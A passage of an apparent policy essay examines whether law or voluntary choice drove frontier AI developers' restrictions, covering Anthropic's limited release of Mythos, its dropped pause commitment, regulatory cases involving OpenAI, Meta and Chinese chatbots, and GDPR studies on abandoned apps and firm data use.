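In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, including some that maintain widely used software. Its stated aim was to let them repair the flaws before attackers found them. No authority is known to have ordered the restriction or threatened to punish a wider release. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons, since a large model is expensive to run and scarce access can be valuable, but its actions fit its stated aim.

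Anthropic's decision also made it harder for officials to examine Mythos, one of the most dangerous models yet built. The European Commission, which supervises such models in Europe, had difficulty getting access. It could not use the AI Act to demand it until 2 August, so it had to negotiate, and Anthropic decided which outsiders could study the model.

Two months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped the unilateral part of a safety commitment. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training or release if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other developers did. Jared Kaplan told TIME that such promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

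No authority is known to have demanded this change either. The US Defense Department was pressing Anthropic that month over limits on military use of Claude, but that dispute concerned what customers could do with the model. California's SB 53 had been in force for less than two months and did not require any developer to promise a pause. Anthropic had supported SB 53 as a way to keep developers from cutting safety programmes to compete, but the law did not stop the company from weakening its own voluntary policy.

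### Borders, training and release

| Case | Official action before the change | Where it applied | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Emergency order | Block in Italy, many product changes across Europe | Release and some later training data |
| Meta's use of European posts | Request or concerns from regulators | EU, with some delay in the UK | Training data |
| Meta's multimodal models | Questions about training data | EU but not the UK | Release |
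| Chinese chatbots | Filing rule already in force | China | Release and some training data |
| OpenAI's pauses | Investigations and lawsuits, but no known order to pause | Everywhere | Training |
| Mythos | None known | Everywhere | Release |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | None known | Everywhere | Conditions for future training and release |

The changes best explained by law were mostly limited to one jurisdiction, and they affected who could use a product or what data went into it. OpenAI's two pauses are the only cases in which a developer stopped training its frontier models, and OpenAI chose to make both. Regulators influenced training at Meta and X, but both companies could keep building models with other data.

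This pattern partly reflects authorities' powers. A national regulator can usually block a service only in its own country, so its orders will produce country-specific restrictions. Companies also choose which reasons to announce, and one that wants a reputation for caution may prefer to attribute holding back to its own judgement.

### Projects that nobody announces

These cases are a biased sample because they were all visible to the public. Italians were already using ChatGPT when it was withdrawn, and Meta had already told Europeans about its plans. The public doesn't hear about a project dropped at an early meeting, whether the objection came from a lawyer, an engineer or the finance department. If legal objections ended many of these projects, the visible cases understate law's influence, but most may have been dropped for technical or financial reasons.

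In the mobile app industry, researchers could count products that disappeared without an announcement. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, comparing how many apps left and entered the store before and after the EU's data-protection regulation took effect in May 2018. They estimated that the regulation led about a third of available apps to leave, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that the regulation reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

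The entry figure matters most here because no one makes a public announcement about an app that was never written. But the study relies heavily on a change over time in a store that serves the whole world, so other events of 2018 could account for part of that change. That August, for example, Google began requiring new apps to support a recent version of Android. The study also measures only lost products and leaves out the value of better privacy.

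Later work with a clearer comparison group also found that the regulation changed what companies did. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. The European firms reduced data storage by 26% and data processing by 15%, relative to the American firms.

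Neither result transfers easily to frontier AI. A programmer working alone may abandon an app because of a few thousand euros in legal costs, while OpenAI can spread a much larger bill over hundreds of millions of users. Still, the studies show that law can prevent projects even when no one brings a case. Testing whether this happens at frontier developers would require lists of the projects they considered as well as those they announced.

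### Evidence for the three views

The Italian case fits the reactive view because the Garante acted only after a breach and four months of public use. OpenAI's pauses were also reactions, but to accidents inside the company. The Chinese rule and Meta's pause fit the view badly. The rule was in force before most of the chatbots it governs existed, and Meta paused before it had trained on the posts in question.

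Both cases support the steering view, though neither shows a developer giving up a frontier model because of law. The Meta case also fails the strictest test, which requires a developer to change its behavior because of a duty that no authority has yet enforced against anyone. By 2024 European regulators had been imposing fines under the data-protection regulation for years, so Meta had good reason to take a request seriously.

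The way Meta's pause ended is the most useful detail for the mutual-shaping view. Meta proposed a plan, regulators objected and wrote a general opinion, and Meta returned with a revised version that the Irish regulator amended again, so the resulting safeguards came from both sides. Anthropic's dropped commitment shows that a company can withdraw a promise that never becomes law, as Anthropic did when its competitors did not follow.
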